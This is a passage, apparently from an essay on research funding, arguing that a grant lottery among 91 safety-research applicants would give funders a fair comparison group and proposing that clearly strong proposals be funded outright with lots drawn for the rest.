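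A lottery would also give funders a fair comparison group, which grant records lack. Only chance would separate the 33 winners from the 58 others, so a funder could check two years later how many people in each group were still doing safety research and what they had produced. With so few projects, only a large difference would be convincing, and some of the losers would find money elsewhere. A funder could make more use of reviewers' judgment by funding the clearly best proposals outright and drawing lots only for the remaining grants.
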